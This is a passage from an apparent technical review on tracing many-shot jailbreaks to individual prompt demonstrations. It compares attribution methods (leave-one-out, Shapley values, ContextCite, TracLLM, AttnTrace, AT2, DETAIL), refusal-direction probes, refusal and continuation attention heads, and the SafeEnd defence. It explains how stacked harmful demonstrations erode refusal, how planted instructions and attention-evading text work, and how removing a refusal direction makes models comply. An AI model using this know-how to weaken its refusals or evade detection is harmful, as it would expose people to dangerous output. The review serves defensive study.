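| Shapley | 0.0147 | 3.75 | 100% |

All three scores are right, because each measures a different quantity. Deleting one demonstration from the full prompt raises the NLL by only 0.00049. Dividing the whole effect fairly among the demonstrations gives each a share 30 times larger. The linear fit gives the value of one more demonstration when about half are present.

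The scores are inaccurate when used to answer a question they were not designed for. Removing 128 of 255 demonstrations raises the NLL by 0.10, but the sum of 128 leave-one-out scores predicts a rise of 0.06, the linear fit predicts 0.18, and the Shapley values predict 1.88. The NLL falls steeply as the first demonstrations are added and barely changes as the last ones are added, so a single number per demonstration cannot describe both effects.

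The growth test shows the problem with leave-one-out most clearly. The table gives the total effect for prompts of different lengths, and the sum of the leave-one-out scores in each:

| Demonstrations | Total effect | Sum of leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 3.00 | 0.49 |
| 63 | 3.50 | 0.25 |
| 255 | 3.75 | 0.12 |

The scores add up to less as the jailbreak gets stronger. Shapley values add up to the total effect at every prompt length, but only because their definition requires it. They would pass this test even if the tester had assigned the scores to the wrong demonstrations.

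To recover the growth curve, the tester has to remove groups of many sizes. For example, the tester could keep random sets of 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63 and 127 demonstrations, with 20 sets of each size, and average the NLL at each size. Including the full and empty prompts, this takes 142 runs, fewer than leave-one-out. Anyone who has sampled orders for Shapley values already has the data, because each order includes prompts of every size. The tester only needs to save the intermediate results before averaging them into scores.

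### What the usual quality measures miss

Neither the LDS nor the top-k drop would show any of these differences. The LDS compares rankings, and in this example a prompt with more demonstrations always makes the reply more likely. So any method that gives every demonstration the same positive score gets a perfect LDS of 1, whether that score is 0.00049, 0.0147 or 1,000, and so does a program that just counts dialogues. The top-5 drop is 0.0025 for every method, including random selection, because removing any five demonstrations has the same effect.

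A tester should therefore compare the predicted and actual sizes of the changes as well as their order, and should include removals much larger and much smaller than half the prompt. ContextCite's random prompts don't cover this range. If each of 255 demonstrations has an even chance of staying, 95 per cent of the prompts will contain between about 112 and 143 of them, so they give the fit no information about the steep part of the curve.

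### When no demonstration stands out

ContextCite and TracLLM both rely on the assumption that a few parts of the prompt account for most of its influence on the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. In the worked example, removing one demonstration changes the probability by a factor of 1.0005, so none of the 255 demonstrations is relevant by that standard.

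The LASSO would probably set almost all the weights to zero. In half-full prompts, the true weight of each demonstration is about 0.005 in log-odds. At the penalty Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the LASSO keeps only weights above roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on whether the program rescales its inputs first. With enough runs, the fit would set all 255 weights to zero. With few runs, any nonzero weight would be due to chance, and a reader might think that demonstration was important. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found lower LDS values when they scored single words instead of sentences, and suggested that this may be because a statement depends on many words at once.

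Searching for the top five demonstrations works no better. All groups of equal size have equal scores, so TracLLM chooses among them at random. The scores also stop matching those for the original prompt as the search removes demonstrations. In the last round, only ten are left, and their Shapley values, measured in NLL, would be about 0.28 each, 19 times their value in the full prompt. AttriBoT's group shortcut also inflates scores. If it kept 45 of the 255 demonstrations, their leave-one-out scores would be 13 times their values in the full prompt.

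Repeating the search until the reply changes worked for ten planted instructions, but here it would take far longer. A tester would have to remove 238 demonstrations to halve the probability of the harmful reply from 78 to 39 per cent, which would take 48 rounds at five per round. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible texts when either any one of them is enough for the reply or all of them are necessary, but a many-shot jailbreak meets neither condition. The proof also requires K to be at least the number of responsible texts, and with K in the hundreds the search would save no time.

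Real demonstrations differ in strength, so leave-one-out can be more useful than its tiny scores suggest. If the reply depends on a single total to which each demonstration adds its own amount, all the scores shrink by about the same factor and their ranking stays the same. However, a strong demonstration will rank too low if the prompt contains a near-duplicate of it. Rounding error can also change the ranking. Liu and colleagues found that reusing stored computations slightly changed their scores, though it would make no difference in exact arithmetic. Such errors could easily be larger than a difference of 0.0005.

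### Groups, log-odds and more runs

Removing demonstrations in groups helps with both duplicates and noise. Yuan and colleagues used a model to find other passages that stated the same fact, then covered them all together. This left far fewer answers intact than covering one passage did, and closed 78 per cent of the gap to covering every known occurrence. Covering the same extra amount of unrelated text had almost no effect. For a many-shot prompt, a tester could group demonstrations by topic or position and compare the effect of removing each group with that of removing the same number of demonstrations at random. If the difference is large, the number of demonstrations removed does not fully account for the group's effect.

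Adding up leave-one-out scores is also more accurate for small groups. In the worked example, removing 15 demonstrations raises the NLL by 4 per cent more than the sum of their scores, whereas removing all 255 raises it by 30 times the sum. AttriBoT's assumption that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' effects may therefore be accurate enough for choosing among small groups, even when it is far off for the whole prompt.

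The methods agree more closely when the effect is measured in log-odds instead of NLL. In the example, the total effect in log-odds is 5.24 and the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.56, which is 11 per cent of the total, compared with 3 per cent in NLL. If every demonstration added the same amount of evidence, as in the Bayesian model, and the log-odds of the reply tracked that evidence, all three methods would give the same score. A gap between leave-one-out and Shapley scores in log-odds is therefore evidence that each further demonstration adds less, as under a power law. For long replies, the choice of scale makes practically no difference. When the NLL is several hundred, p is so close to zero that the log-odds nearly equal the log-probability, so ContextCite would in effect fit the NLL with its sign reversed.

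More runs can compensate for small effects, but the number needed can be very large. Suppose that interactions between demonstrations add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the log-odds of each half-full prompt. If the tester compares prompts with and without a given demonstration, estimating a weight of 0.005 with a standard error of 0.001 would take about 40,000 runs. Estimating the combined weight of 16 such demonstrations with the same relative precision would take about 160 runs, if they are added or removed as a group.

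How the tester samples the prompts also matters. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model like ContextCite's but gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full prompts, so that its coefficients estimate Shapley values. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it identified influential sentences less well than ContextCite, especially with few runs. Kernel SHAP would still be better for dividing the total effect of a many-shot prompt among its parts, while ContextCite's even sampling is better for finding a few strong parts.

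### When the model would have complied anyway

The model's own training can make a demonstration unnecessary, just as other demonstrations can. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026) by fine-tuning three open models on cybersecurity texts. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with six supporting passages, three from the training texts and three from texts it had not seen. They ran four attribution methods, including ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, on each model before and after the fine-tuning.

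The scores from these three methods, which all depend on the probability of the reply, generally fell after training. Scores from the fourth, TokenShapley, which uses the model's hidden states, changed only slightly. The rankings also changed, with agreement before and after training between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and the top places count most. If each ranking covered the six passages, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance. Some of this instability may come from noise in the methods or other effects of fine-tuning rather than the new knowledge.

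Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in training. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They argue that the LDS and top-k drop cannot detect such problems, because both measure how well a method predicts the effects of removal, which favours methods built on removal.

They count a low score for a helpful passage as an error because the passage contains the knowledge needed for the answer. For a jailbreak, a low score would often be correct. If a model would have answered the harmful request without any demonstrations, the demonstrations did not cause its compliance, however harmful they are. Dai and Patel's Llama model answered a third of the target queries without demonstrations. On those queries, a tool that gave the demonstrations large scores would be wrong, and so would a tester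 who counted small scores as failures.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge found a related limit in *Cited but Unused* (November 2026). They changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages given to a model. If the model repeated the new value, it had used the passages, and if it gave the original one, it had relied on memory. Leave-one-out scores separated the two kinds of answer only weakly. ContextCite, tested on one model, did no better than chance. They argue that deleting a passage removes support for an answer without favouring another, so the model can fall back on its remaining sources or on memory. Replacing the fact forces the model to choose between two values.

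The equivalent for a jailbreak is to keep a demonstration's request and replace the assistant's answer with a refusal. This should change the reply more than deletion does, because it adds evidence for refusing and also removes evidence for complying. The result is easier to detect, but it combines two effects, so it isn't comparable with a leave-one-out score.

A low leave-one-out score can therefore mean that the demonstration has no influence, that other demonstrations compensate for its removal, or that the model would have complied anyway. Two other measurements help distinguish these cases. The NLL with no demonstrations shows how likely the model already was to comply. The NLL with only that demonstration shows its effect on its own. In the worked example, the demonstration alone lowers the NLL by 1.17, about 2,400 times its leave-one-out score.

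## Attribution from attention weights and hidden states

Removal methods take dozens to thousands of model runs to explain one reply. Three other tools avoid most of this computation by using numbers the model computes anyway. AttnTrace and AT2 use attention weights, while DETAIL uses hidden states, which are the activations at a chosen layer. All three need access to a model's internals, so an investigator studying a closed model's reply has to run them on an open model.

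An attention head gives each token a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1.

### AttnTrace

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, look for the few texts in a long prompt that led to a given reply. Wang also led the work on TracLLM, which has the same aim. AttnTrace has three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and reply together. For each prompt token, average the weights it receives from the reply's tokens, across all heads and layers.
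2. Score each text by the average of its five highest-weighted tokens. Attention within a text tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the weights on the rest are noisy.
3. Repeat this on 30 random subsets, each with 40 per cent of the texts, and average the scores.

The third step deals with texts that encourage the same reply, which have to share attention because the weights have a fixed total. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the largest weight that any of m similar tokens can receive, which is 1/m if the tokens are indistinguishable to the head. When they replaced up to ten harmless documents in a prompt with false ones, the largest weight fell as the number of false documents rose.

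For tokens that differ, the limit takes the form

1 / (1 + (m − 1) e^(−c√m)),

where c is larger when the tokens are less alike. With c = 0.5, the limit is 0.35 for 10 tokens but 0.92 for 255, so in long prompts it hardly restricts the weights at all. The measurements are better evidence of sharing than the proof.

The main test was the one described earlier for TracLLM, with five copies of a malicious instruction in a long document. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue:

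| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

In a second test, five of the 50 documents retrieved for each question were false. On the HotpotQA dataset, AttnTrace found 95 per cent of the false documents and TracLLM found 80 per cent. Removing the passages that AttnTrace identified also stopped most attacks. With three planted instructions, the attack success rate on MuSiQue fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent.

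AttnTrace worked about as well when another model had written the reply. When Llama supplied the attention weights for replies from GPT-5, removal cut the success rate from 60 per cent to zero. This makes the method convenient to use, but it also suggests that the scores depend largely on how each text relates to the reply, and less on what happened inside the model that wrote it. Given the same demonstrations and the same harmful reply, Llama would produce the same scores even if the original model would have complied without any demonstrations.

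Precision and recall are not useful measures when all the texts are harmful demonstrations. Any five of 255, even five chosen at random, would give perfect precision, and recall could not exceed 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that AttnTrace can still rank the texts when an attacker controls the whole prompt, but they don't test whether the ranking is correct.

The ranking could well be due to chance. The published formula gives a text a score of zero for every subset that leaves it out, then divides the total by 30, however many subsets included the text. Each demonstration would appear in 12 subsets on average, but with 255 demonstrations, the most frequent would appear in about 19 and the least frequent in about 5. Even if all had equal influence, the most frequent would score nearly four times as high as the least frequent. Dividing each demonstration's total by the number of subsets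 it appeared in would correct this.

### AT2

Averaging over all heads treats them as equally informative, although they do different jobs. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang also led the work on ContextCite. Their method, AT2, scores text i as

score_i = Σ θ_h A_hi,

where A_hi is the attention from the reply to text i in head h, and θ_h is that head's coefficient.

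The coefficients come from removal experiments. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers 32 times removed about half of the prompt's tokens at random and recorded the log-odds of the original reply. They then chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds. This takes about 64,000 model runs, but it only has to be done once for each model. Scoring a new reply then takes less than half the time of a single run.

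The AT2 paper tested the method on three models, using 400 examples from each dataset. Some tasks involved attributing summaries and answers to documents, and others a final answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning. On the top-5 drop and the LDS, AT2 did about as well as a ContextCite-style regression that used many removals for every reply. It consistently beat average attention, and coefficients learned from general-purpose data worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself.

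The coefficients do not always transfer so well. In the false-document test on HotpotQA, AT2 found 66 per cent of the planted texts, while average attention found 75 per cent. For jailbreaks, it would be safer to train the coefficients on prompts that contain demonstrations.

AT2 has one clear advantage over AttnTrace for this purpose because its coefficients can be negative. If a head attends to warnings or refusals, AT2 could learn that the head's attention makes a harmful reply less likely. AttnTrace's scores are never negative, so it cannot reproduce Dai and Patel's finding that harmless dialogues protect Llama and Gemma.

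However, AT2's scores have no fixed scale. Multiplying every coefficient by ten leaves the correlations unchanged, so the scores don't necessarily add up to the demonstrations' total effect. To run the growth test, a tester would have to refit the coefficients to the actual sizes of the changes, using prompts with many different shot counts.

Removing demonstrations also provides little guidance when they are interchangeable. The log-odds then depend only on how many remain, and any head that spreads its attention evenly over the demonstrations predicts the log-odds well. AT2 could learn to rely on heads that in effect count demonstrations.

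### DETAIL

The third tool was designed for demonstrations. *DETAIL* (2024) starts from theoretical work suggesting that models learn from examples in a prompt by doing something like fitting a regression internally. The method fits such a regression explicitly:

1. Run the model once and take a hidden state for each demonstration, at the last token before its label.
2. Fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the labels from the hidden states.
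3. Estimate how the regression's error on the target query would change if one demonstration counted slightly more.

The third step uses an influence function, a standard tool for tracing a trained model's predictions to its training data. For demonstration z and query q, the score is

I(q, z) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the error with respect to the regression's coefficients, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The term H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the coefficients would shift if z counted more, and ∇L(q) converts this into an effect on the query. A higher score means the demonstration is more helpful. Using the demonstration itself in place of the query gives its self-influence, which tends to be high for examples that don't fit with the others.

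In the main test, each of 100 prompts contained 20 classification examples, four of them with wrong labels. The labels were meaningless letters, so the model had to learn them from the examples. Ranking by self-influence found the mislabelled examples much sooner than leave-one-out did. Leave-one-out did little better than chance and took about ten times as long. The comparison slightly favours DETAIL, because self-influence measures whether an example disagrees with the rest, while leave-one-out measures its effect on one query, which may be small even if the label is wrong.

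In another experiment, which is closer to the second test for attribution tools, the researchers removed ten of the 20 examples and measured how accurately Llama-2-7B sorted news stories by topic on the AG News dataset. Accuracy was 14.5 per cent after they removed the ten highest-scoring examples, 36 per cent after they removed ten at random and 52.5 per cent after they removed the ten lowest-scoring.

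In a similar experiment, attention scores did no better than chance. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, accuracy was 62.7 per cent after removing ten examples chosen by attention scores, 65.4 after removing ten at random and 74.7 after removing ten chosen by DETAIL. Attention had done much better at finding planted instructions, probably because those instructions differ from the text around them, whereas demonstrations resemble one another. A many-shot jailbreak is more like a set of demonstrations. The experiment used a simple sum of attention over each example, so AttnTrace or AT2 might have done better.

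DETAIL needs a label for every demonstration. The yes-or-no personality questions supply one, and for longer replies a tester could use "complied" or "refused". But in a standard many-shot jailbreak the assistant always complies, so the labels are all the same and the regression has little to fit. If the hidden states were also identical, each demonstration's score under the published algorithm would fall roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and the total would level off.

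A tester could adapt the main test by planting a few refusals among the compliant dialogues. DETAIL's self-influence scores should then pick out the refusals. Success would show that DETAIL can find exceptions, but not that it can find the demonstrations that made the model comply.

### Why a falling score is not a power law

Attention weights also fall roughly as 1/n when a head spreads its attention evenly. Suppose that each demonstration gets the same weight and the rest of the prompt gets r times as much. Each demonstration's share is then 1/(n + r), and together they receive n/(n + r), as in the averaging model described earlier. With r = 10, the shares are:

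| Demonstrations | Share of each | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.1% | 29% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 62% |
| 64 | 1.4% | 86% |
| 256 | 0.4% | 96% |

The attention shares fall as 1/n because the weights must add up to 1. They would fall in the same way for a long series of recipes, or if α were zero and the demonstrations had no effect. This pattern is easy to mistake for the power law, which implies that one more demonstration adds about α/n to the log-odds of the harmful reply when that reply is already likely.

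The decline can occur even when attention is uneven. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives a 1/n decline for standard attention in general. To keep a constant weight on a few tokens as the prompt grows, a head would have to raise their scores relative to the rest in proportion to log n.

Dilution can be a problem for the model as well as for the tester. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies it as the cause when models fail to find the right document among very many, and *MateICL* (2025) describes how it increases with the number of demonstrations. A falling weight may therefore reflect a real change in how the model uses each demonstration, but it still doesn't measure how much the demonstration changes the reply.

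Adding up the shares doesn't solve the problem, because the total rises and levels off whether or not behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues measured safety classifiers' attention to a harmful passage. When harmless text surrounded the passage, its share of attention shrank as the prompt grew, but when copies of the passage filled the prompt, their combined share was higher in the longest prompts than in the shortest. The total therefore depends partly on how much of the prompt is harmful.

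Ackerman and Panickssery's two versions of Llama allow a direct check, because the demonstrations make only one of them rude. If the attention scores fall along the same curve in both, the curve comes from the way attention works and not from the jailbreak.

### Whether attention shows causation

Critics have long argued that attention weights are not explanations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite two 2019 studies. Jain and Wallace found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance and could often be changed without much effect on the output. Serrano and Smith found that the weights gave some indication of the effect of setting them to zero, but that gradients predicted this better.

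An attention weight measures how much a head draws on a token, but not what later layers do with the information. A model also attends to text relevant to any likely reply, not only the one it gives. If it is close to refusing, it may attend strongly to a warning and still comply. AttnTrace would then rank the warning as a leading cause of the harmful reply.

The main reply to this objection is to test the scores by removing passages. AT2 learns from such removals, and removing the passages AttnTrace ranks highest stops the attack. Wang and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for malicious text that worked without attracting the model's attention. In tests on 50 questions, AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first in every successful attack.

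This is good evidence for prompts with a few influential texts, but weaker for many-shot jailbreaks, where removing any five demonstrations may have almost no effect. AT2 also ignores interactions between tokens, as its developers acknowledge, so it can't represent one demonstration making another redundant. None of the three tools' main tests used a many-shot jailbreak, and their prompts contained at most ten planted texts or 20 demonstrations.

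### What individual heads do

Researchers can also test causation by disabling an attention head and measuring the change in the reply. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Overthinking the Truth*, using an early and harmless analogue of the many-shot jailbreak. They gave models false demonstrations, which were up to 40 classification examples with consistently wrong labels. For most datasets, the gap in accuracy between correct and false demonstrations grew with the number of examples. The models were copying the false pattern rather than just making random errors.

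Halawi and colleagues then read off the prediction that each layer would give if the model stopped there. Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or false, but then diverged sharply. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, skipping the layers after the sixteenth raised accuracy with false examples from 37 to 48 per cent. Disabling only the attention heads in those layers had almost the same effect. Skipping late layers helped much less in GPT-NeoX, and disabling its late heads alone didn't help.

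They traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Disabling five of these heads, about 1 per cent of the total, reduced the accuracy gap by an average of 38.9 per cent across 14 datasets and hardly changed accuracy with correct examples. More than half of the gap remained, so other components must also contribute. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later identified two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations.

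A safety-trained model also has attention heads that work against compliance. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied a different jailbreak in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used path patching, which copies one head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the model's predictions change. They found a small number of influential heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. Disabling some of them made harmful answers more common, so these heads support refusal. Others support continuing the text, since harmful answers became rarer without them.

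The printed formula for the patching score seems to be reversed, because it would give the highest score to a head with no effect. The later experiments are stronger evidence. A defence that strengthened the influence of the refusal heads relative to the continuation heads lowered Llama's harmful-response rate on one benchmark from 26 to 11 per cent. The same procedure with randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 24 per cent.

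The refusal heads also had different roles in the two models, mainly helping to recognise harmful requests in Llama and to produce the refusal in Qwen. Coefficients that AT2 learned on one model might therefore be misleading on another.

Deng and colleagues tested only single harmful requests and leave multi-turn jailbreaks to future work. But if many-shot jailbreaks involve a similar competition, averaging over all heads would be a serious mistake. It would treat a refusal head's attention to a harmful demonstration as evidence that the demonstration caused compliance, when it may have helped the model recognise the danger.

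To find out, a researcher could disable each group of heads at several shot counts and measure the NLL of the harmful reply. If disabling the copying heads flattened the curve of NLL against shot count, those heads would account for much of the effect of added demonstrations. If it only raised the NLL by the same proportion at every shot count, that effect would have to come from elsewhere in the model.

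## Probing a model's activations as demonstrations are added

A probe gives a single number for the whole prompt, unlike an attribution method. A tester can record this number at the target query while adding demonstrations, then compare the resulting curve with the rise in harmful replies.

### How researchers find a refusal direction

Researchers usually find a refusal direction in the same way as the rudeness direction described earlier, by subtracting one average activation from another. They use two sets of short prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and record the activation h at one chosen layer and token:

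v = average h over harmful prompts − average h over harmless prompts.

They then scale v to length one. To get a reading for a new prompt, they project its activation at the same layer and token onto v by taking the dot product. A high reading means the activation resembles those of the harmful prompts along this one direction.

The meaning of v depends on which token's activations are used to compute it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) computes two directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction give a harmfulness direction, which tracks whether the model recognises harmful content. Activations at the formatting token after the instruction give a refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly at right angles by layer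 27, so a tester who reads only layer 12 can't distinguish recognising harm from preparing to refuse.

There is also causal evidence that the refusal direction affects whether models refuse. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding this direction to the activations of 13 open chat models made them refuse harmless requests, and that removing it made them answer harmful ones.

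Finding a good direction takes some searching. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared candidates from 16 layers and 7 token positions in each model. A reading from a single token can be unreliable. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that an ordinary typo sharply changes the activation at that token, but that the change fades within a few tokens, so a probe placed slightly later still works.

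### A steady drift towards the benign side

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen and colleagues placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful query and recorded the activation at the final token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used principal component analysis (which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most) rather than a difference of averages. They fitted two axes to a balanced set of isolated harmful and benign prompts, so the axes should mainly separate the two kinds.

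The activations for prompts with one demonstration lay among those of the harmful prompts. Those for 16 demonstrations formed a separate cluster on the benign side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 lay in order in between. Both models showed this pattern. Kejia Chen and colleagues conclude that each demonstration moves the query's representation slightly further from the region where the model refuses.

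However, they did not repeat the measurement with harmless demonstrations. All their demonstrated requests began with the same words and all the answers were bulleted lists, so the activations may have moved partly because the model was picking up a format. Dai and Patel's Llama picked up a format from demonstrations while still refusing requests. The query also came later in the conversation as demonstrations were added, which may have contributed to the drift. Repeating the measurement with sixteen harmless dialogues in the same format would show how much of the drift depends on the harmful content.

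The drift is also hard to match with behaviour. At 16 demonstrations the whole cluster had crossed to the benign side, yet Qwen gave harmful answers to only 22 per cent of queries at 32 demonstrations and 39.5 per cent at 256. If the side of the plot decided whether the model refused, Qwen would have answered nearly all of them. The fixed query may have been easier to jailbreak than most, so the two results could both be right. But the published readings stop at 16 demonstrations and the published response rates start at 32, so they can't be used for the growth test.

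### Why the order of the clusters isn't enough

Five clusters in the right order show little about how fast the drift grows. The table gives three made-up patterns of drift, as percentages of the total distance covered from 1 to 16 demonstrations. In the last column, the remaining distance to a fixed limit shrinks as n^(−0.5).

| Demonstrations | Same step each time | Grows with log n | Power law |
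|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% | 39% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 47% | 75% | 86% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three patterns put the clusters in the same order, but with different distances between neighbours. Each shot count is double the one before, so the distances double each time if every demonstration adds the same amount, stay equal if the drift grows with log n, and shrink under the power law. Kejia Chen and colleagues call the drift "near-linear" but report no distances. They may mean only that the clusters lie along a straight line, which is possible under all three patterns.

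### Demonstrations as temporary fine-tuning

Kejia Chen and colleagues explain the drift as implicit fine-tuning. On their account, demonstrations in the prompt change the model's computations as training on them would, but only for that prompt. In real fine-tuning, each demonstration contributes a gradient, which indicates how to change the parameters to make that demonstration's reply more likely. The sum of these gradients determines how the parameters change.

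Part of the argument is an algebraic identity. In each layer, attention passes a vector A to a weight matrix W. Adding context changes A to A + ΔA. The new output, W(A + ΔA), is exactly what a different matrix would produce from the original A:

W + (W ΔA) Aᵀ / ‖A‖².

The effect of context can therefore always be described as a temporary change in the weights. This is equally true of harmless context, such as a recipe, so the identity doesn't show that the change resembles training on harmful data.

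The rest of the argument assumes that resemblance. It defines the query's new activation as the one that a gradient step on the demonstrations would produce, then approximates the resulting movement as

ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ J gᵢ.

Here N is the number of demonstrations, gᵢ is the gradient for demonstration i, η is the step size, and J describes how the query's activation responds to changes in the parameters. A researcher could test the assumption by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and checking whether the query's activation moves in the same direction. The paper reports no such comparison.

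The formula also conflicts with the drift it is meant to explain. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, and the average gradient of 16 random demonstrations has the same expected value as the gradient of one. Going from one demonstration to 16 should therefore leave the cluster centres in place and shrink the scatter caused by the choice of demonstrations to about a quarter. In the experiment, the centres moved. The paper's equation for real fine-tuning uses a sum, which would make the expected drift 16 times as large at 16 demonstrations as at one. The plot doesn't establish that pattern either, and the approximation holds only for small movements.

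The averaging model from earlier could explain a growing drift more simply, without any resemblance to fine-tuning. If the drift is the demonstrations' average effect times their share of attention, n/(n + r), then with r = 10 it grows nearly sevenfold between 1 demonstration and 16 and later levels off.

### One safety demonstration against many harmful ones

If harmful demonstrations act like harmful training, an example of a refusal should push the other way. This idea led Kejia Chen and colleagues to the single safety demonstration described earlier, a defence they call SafeEnd. These are the harmful-response rates on two benchmarks with the demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, placed after the target query, in per cent:

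| Model | HarmBench, no defence | HarmBench, SafeEnd | AdvBench, no defence | AdvBench, SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 74.8 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 |

(The paper labels these as results for 32 demonstrations, but its text gives Qwen's 39.5 per cent as the top of a range that runs up to 256 demonstrations.) An older defence that puts ten safety examples in the prompt lowered Llama's HarmBench rate only to 55 per cent, and a fine-tuning method called MUSE lowered it to 25 per cent. SafeEnd barely changed Llama's score on school mathematics problems, which went from 78.1 to 77.8, or its refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark, which rose from 9.0 to 9.2 per cent.

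SafeEnd's success is much weaker evidence for the theory behind it. In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The safety demonstration comes after the target query, so it can't change the query's activation. The paper's formula for the defence, which adds a safety displacement to that activation, therefore can't be right. SafeEnd must work through later tokens, where the reply begins.

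A sum of gradients is also the same in any order, yet the safety demonstration did far less at the start or in the middle of the prompt than at the end. If the harmful effect kept accumulating, a single safety demonstration should eventually be too weak to counter it. But with SafeEnd, Qwen's rate stayed at or below 3.5 per cent from 32 harmful demonstrations to 256, while without it the rate nearly doubled. Kejia Chen and colleagues suggest that an explicit refusal produces an unusually large gradient. That might explain why one refusal is enough against 32 harmful demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why the defence shows no sign of weakening against 256.

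A simpler explanation is that the model imitates the refusal right before its reply. It can't be doing this every time, since it still answers harmless questions almost as well as before. A tester could learn more by measuring activations along the refusal direction where the reply begins, with and without the safety demonstration.

### Using a probe to score single demonstrations

The total drift doesn't identify the demonstrations that caused it. To score them, a tester can place the target query after the first demonstration, then after the first two, and so on, reading the probe each time. Suppose the refusal reading is 6.0 with no demonstrations, 5.1 after one, 4.9 after two and 3.2 after three. The three demonstrations score 0.9, 0.2 and 1.7, which add up to the total fall of 2.8. The method takes little computation if the program reuses its results for the earlier demonstrations.

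The scores depend on the order of the demonstrations, and averaging them over random orders gives Shapley values for the probe reading. The tester can also compute leave-one-out scores from the probe, but these have the same weakness with redundant demonstrations as NLL-based scores.

The tester can use even less compute by reading the probe at the end of every demonstrated request in a single run. These requests differ in how harmful they are, so the tester should subtract the reading each gives on its own.

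All these scores measure influence on the probe, which may differ from influence on the reply, so the tester still has to check the ranking by removing demonstrations and measuring the NLL.

### A direction for who is speaking

Anil and colleagues made an early measurement of this kind, though of a different property, in their 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking. They wanted to know why the attack still worked when they changed the labels for the two speakers. They averaged the activations at the "user" label and at the "assistant" label over 1,000 ordinary conversations, and took the difference between the two averages as a user-to-assistant direction. In 100 other conversations, they replaced the labels with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and measured how closely the activations at those words matched the direction.

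Within the first few exchanges, the activations at each new label came to match the correct role. This happened even when the conversation opened with the assistant's message, which at first made the model represent the two roles the wrong way round. With the usual labels, the readings hardly changed.

This probe tracks something the model learns from the prompt, but it would fail the growth test for harm. Its output changes mostly over the first few exchanges, whereas Claude 2.0's harmful-response rate was still rising at 205 demonstrations. It also responds to ordinary conversations. A tester could use it as a control to check whether a supposed harm probe is only tracking the format.

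### Steering while adding demonstrations

Probe readings are only observational evidence. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations, which they call steering, and see whether the replies change. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues did this while also varying the number of demonstrations. They predicted that

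log-odds = b + a m + γ n^(1−α).

Here b is the log-odds of the behaviour with no demonstrations or steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The demonstrations' contribution depends on γ and α. Because the effects of steering and demonstrations add, steering should raise or lower the whole curve without changing what each demonstration contributes. For example, if b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the behaviour reaches a 50% probability after 36 demonstrations. Steering that adds 1 to the log-odds reduces this to 25, and steering that subtracts 1 increases it to 49.

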